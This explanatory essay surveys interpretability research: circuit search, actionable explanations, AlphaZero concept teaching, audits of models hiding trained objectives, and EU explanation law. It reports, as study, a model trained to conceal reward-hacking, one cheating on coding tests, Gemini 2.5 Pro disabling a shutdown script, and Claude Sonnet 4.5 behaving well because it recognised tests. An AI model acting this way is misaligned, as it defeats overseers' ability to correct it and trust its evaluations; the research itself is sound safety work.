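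A more modest goal is to find a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one neuron that it is known to need. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, and it is easy to find. One way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The circuit may still contain many neurons that it doesn't need. A well-known program for finding circuits also removes one part at a time, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because it finds quasi-minimal circuits. A large circuit in a published study is therefore weak evidence that the model has no smaller one.

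These results cover the worst case, and people solve many NP-hard problems well enough in practice. For a single input, researchers can translate the search into a standard logic problem for which good programs exist. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. They also require a circuit to match the network's output exactly, whereas researchers usually accept a match of 80% or 90%. Nobody has shown that finding an approximate circuit like this is equally hard.

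### Length, search and understanding

An explanation can fail because it is too long, because nobody can find it, or because nobody can understand it, and each problem can occur without the others. The hotel's list of codes is long but easy to find and understand. A circuit of twelve familiar features might exist in a network so large that no practical search would find it. A one-line explanation might depend on a concept that humans don't understand.

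Computing power and better AI systems help most with the search. They might also help with understanding, if an AI can teach people some of the concepts it uses. But they can't shorten the shortest complete explanation. An AI could write the ten-million-volume manual and answer questions from it, but each answer would leave out nearly all of the manual.

A complete explanation of a capable language model would very probably be too long for a person to read from beginning to end, if only because the model has learned so many unrelated facts. But some large explanations could be shorter. If a search produces an unreadable graph of 500 nodes, it may have missed a graph of 50 that is just as accurate. Researchers can't tell from the size of the graph alone whether a smaller one exists, so they should try several search methods before concluding that the behaviour has no simpler explanation.

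## Should explanations be judged by what people can do with them?

A complete explanation of a capable model would be too long to read, so every usable explanation leaves something out. What it can safely leave out depends on what the reader is trying to do. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations by the decisions they lead to, as well as by how well they describe the model.

They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions with a purpose outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. Deleting mislabelled reviews from the film network's training data counts if nobody would have deleted them without the explanation. Using one circuit to find another doesn't count, because its purpose is within interpretability.

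An explanation can be more or less actionable, depending on how precisely the researchers describe the action (concreteness) and how strong the evidence is that the action helps (validation). Suppose a researcher finds that the film network treats words of praise in sarcastic reviews as signs of a positive review. This finding is more actionable if the researcher specifies how to correct the error and shows that the correction works.

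| What the researcher reports | Concreteness | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| "This could help with sarcasm." | low | low |
| "Add 2,000 labelled sarcastic reviews to the training data." | high | low |
| The same advice, and a retrained network that makes 40% fewer mistakes on sarcastic reviews | high | high |

An explanation can meet the definition by changing a decision without improving it. It would do so even if it led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis, so concreteness is worth little without validation.

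Researchers often fail to make their work actionable even when they try. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also describe successes. In one, researchers identified which demonstrations were making a robot worse at its task, and matched or beat the best existing results with 33% of the original training data.

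### Who will use the explanation?

Orgad and colleagues list five audiences and the kind of explanation each one needs. The last column shows what this might mean for the loan network.

| Audience | Possible action | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | change the training data or the model | analysis of individual training examples, ways to change behaviour | "These 40 applications taught the network to rely on payroll tax." |
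| Engineers who deploy the model | fix failures in one application | reasons for errors | "It rejects people with foreign salaries because they pay no payroll tax." |
| Experts, such as clinicians or loan officers | check the model's reasoning | explanations in the terms of their field | "It uses debt and payroll tax and ignores the other ten answers." |
| End users | accept or override an output | a general reason in ordinary words | "It rejected you because you have unpaid debt." |
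| Policymakers and auditors | enforce rules | a summary of the whole system | "It rejects nearly all self-employed applicants." |

All five statements could be true of the same network, but most would be useless to someone who needed different information. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs, and a list of influential pixels doesn't show that.

Orgad and colleagues propose three measures for explanations given to people who use a model's outputs. The most direct is whether the explanations improve people's work, for example by making their decisions faster or more accurate. Experiments with users have often failed to find such improvements. The other two measures are understandability and reliability, where reliability means that similar cases get similar explanations. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) cites studies in which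 non-technical users found explanations hard to act on even though the explanations had done well in algorithmic tests.

Understandability is the weakest of these measures. When users are experts, researchers can compare an explanation with established concepts in the field, such as a clinical scoring system. For lay users, researchers often measure whether an explanation seems plausible. Lipton warned that optimising for plausibility can produce misleading explanations.

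For developers, Orgad and colleagues ask whether an intervention based on an explanation works better than simpler methods, such as rewording the prompt or fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). In a benchmark they cite, these simpler methods often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They also ask whether a finding generalises to other models and settings, and whether an intervention is specific, meaning that it changes only the target behaviour.

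An intervention can be fairly specific and still generalise badly. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an AI agent that browses websites and sometimes tries to use buttons or search boxes that don't exist. Shifting its activations in one direction corrected 85% of these invented actions and broke 7% of the valid ones. About a third of the agent's actions were invented, so at these rates errors per 1,000 actions would fall from 326 to about 96. But a small change in how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the effect.

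### Teaching chess to world champions

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's activations for ideas that human players lack. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

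They represented each concept as a direction $v$ in AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero considers many possible lines of play. The researchers compared the line it preferred with worse ones and solved

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every move } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the activations on the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activations on a worse one. The result is a direction with few nonzero entries that measures something the better line has more of. They reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero avoids.

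Most of these directions were not useful for teaching. The researchers tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, and this step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could represent them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a direction, a label or a description. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work.

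An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. The 13 results were eight rises, three ties and two falls, all in whole puzzles, and the usual formula can't give a standard error below about 0.3 for such results. The gain would still be significant with an error of 0.3, but only if the results were independent, and they may not be because they come from just four people.

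It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the concepts. The grandmasters might have improved just as much by studying AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions, since either exercise could teach them to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to such an effect, and they call the study a proof of concept. They compared the two exercises only with AI students, which learned more from concept puzzles than from random positions.

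This comparison matters because anyone with access to AlphaZero can look up its moves. The interpretability work added the choice of which positions to study together. If that choice helped, the grandmasters learned from an explanation that nobody could put into words. Schut and colleagues admit that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Another way to test explanations is to hide something in a model and see whether the explanations help people find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

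Amodei, who heads Anthropic, appears to describe the same exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He reports that several teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. This suggests that explanations contributed to some of the audits. But a success rate of three in four isn't enough to determine how much they contributed, or whether the same teams would have succeeded without them. The teams also can't repeat the exercise with different tools, because they now know the answer.

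Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start fresh each time. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Help given to the agent | Success rate |
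|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, from many automatically written openings | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, in many automatically written settings | 53.2% |
| Another program dictates the start of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| The model's activations are shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Tools that read or change its activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

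One case shows why the choice of baseline matters. In one of the model versions biased against regulating AI, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which surfaced features about AI regulation. This was a large gain over conversation, but well below the 15 of 16 the agent achieved with each of two of the text-based tools.

A hidden behaviour that researchers have trained into a model may also be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead studies behaviours that models picked up without anyone intending it. For example, Google's model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. The names of two parameters, "max" and "min", caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

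An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's text explanations, than with the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues think an implanted behaviour stands out in activations because it has nothing to do with the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the tools rarely connect that cause to the behaviour. Anthropic's text explanations stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

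This result makes the success of audits with implanted objectives less impressive, but it doesn't show that the tools are useless. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent change the model's activations, because that would have come too close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also point out that anyone who wants to know an edit's effect could just try it. It is hardest to tell whether the tools work when nobody can run such a check, which is also when they are most needed.

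### Should research start with a problem or with curiosity?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains why their team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, chooses a "proxy task" that gives objective feedback on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first.

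Their experience with sparse autoencoders helped persuade them. They spent much of 2024 making autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately with few active features, but couldn't tell what a better score was useful for. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers based on a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders did help them discover things they weren't looking for.

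Their approach sometimes makes it unnecessary to explain a model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its task. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they never looked at its activations.

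In other cases, a very incomplete explanation was enough. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers didn't need to know how it did this to suppress the recognition. They used a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Bau, in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), responded to this programme with a story about glass. In 1600, Venetian craftsmen were using their fine glass to make spectacles, which were obviously valuable. Nine years later, Galileo ground Venetian glass into lenses for a telescope, and Venice's senators doubled his salary because the telescope could reveal distant ships. He had no practical reason to point it at the sky, but when he did, he found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI offers a similar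 chance to learn what thinking is, and that researchers should take it even without a practical reason.

Bau does care about use. Of three aims for interpretability, Bau puts helping people understand more first, ahead of catching deceptive models and pure science, and gives the chess study as an example of such help.

One reader objected that Galileo had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves, so he wasn't idly curious. Bau agreed and revised the essay, which brings the two sides closer together. Google DeepMind also leaves room for curiosity, but recommends limiting exploration to a fixed period (its own team aims for two weeks) and then testing the result. Correctly predicting what an intervention will do can be enough to pass. Galileo's discovery of Jupiter's moons would have passed such a test, since anyone with a good telescope could have checked a prediction of where they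 would be the next night.

The remaining disagreement is about research that may take years to become useful. Some of it clearly does prove useful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts gives the example of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern. Their discovery led to better designs for a different family of models. A strict test of actionability would have undervalued the discovery when it was new. But neither a list of successes nor the story of Galileo shows how often such research leads nowhere.

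Orgad and colleagues don't hold exploratory work to their standard. They call such work necessary and ask only that researchers keep track of what it makes possible. This seems right, but it makes the standard less demanding than it sounds. The standard is most useful for judging claims that an explanation will help someone now.

### When a false explanation works

If researchers judge explanations by results, they may reward a false one that happens to work. The bank's salary explanation, for instance, would pass any test based on past applications. Galileo's contemporaries faced a similar problem, since Copernicus's system could be useful for calculation whether or not the Earth moved. According to Bau, most philosophers dismissed the system as a trick for calculation.

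An action can also work for a reason unrelated to the explanation. Adding 2,000 sarcastic reviews to the film network's training data might help however the network handles praise. To credit the explanation, the researcher would have to compare this fix with whatever an engineer would have tried without the explanation. In a stricter test, the researcher would also give some engineers a false explanation of the same length and see whether they do as well as those given the real one.

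Aghzal and colleagues distinguish correcting a behavior from explaining it. Their intervention corrected most of the web agent's invented actions, but they call their explanation of those actions partial. Adjusting the specific parts of the model that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9%. An engineer could use the successful intervention without believing that anyone knows why the agent invents actions.

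Google DeepMind also warns that researchers may optimise for the proxy task instead of the real goal. A lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but still miss a model that deceives people more subtly.

Orgad and colleagues reply that practical tests make false explanations easier to detect, because an artefact of the analysis is unlikely to lead to an intervention that works. Their measures for developers also include faithfulness, and anyone testing for it would reject the salary explanation after changing the salary answer and seeing no effect. So the danger comes mainly from measuring only success at the task. It is smaller for an engineer who can monitor a fix and undo it than for an auditor whose approval covers untested cases.

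An accurate explanation can also fail a test of use. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it was given. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more skilled investigator might have made use of the clue.

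### What the law asks for

Some people in the European Union will have a right to an explanation whether or not researchers can show that explanations help. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

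The Act's preamble adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which is a standard based on what people can do with it. Article 86 doesn't mention features or circuits. A bank might satisfy the article by telling an applicant with unpaid debt that the network recommended rejection because of the debt and that an employee accepted the recommendation. The article doesn't explicitly require the bank to say what the applicant could change, although some researchers call an explanation actionable only if it includes this.

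Truth matters here because applicants act on what the bank tells them. Suppose the bank rejects a freelancer for paying no payroll tax but says the reason was the lack of a salary. The freelancer might take a salaried job abroad, still pay no payroll tax, and be rejected again. The false reason would also make it harder to challenge the real one.

The Act set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets their requirements. For uses such as lending, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter but covers only high-risk systems, so during any delay a bank could argue that its system isn't yet high-risk and therefore isn't covered.

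Other laws affect whether organisations can use models that nobody can explain. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects and requires safeguards such as the right to human intervention. Amodei notes that a legal requirement to explain mortgage decisions can prevent lenders from using opaque models.

Giving the reasons for one decision is much easier than giving a regulator the assurance it may want about a whole model. Orgad and colleagues point out that regulators would need credible evidence that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms, and that researchers mostly can't provide it yet, even for models whose weights are public.
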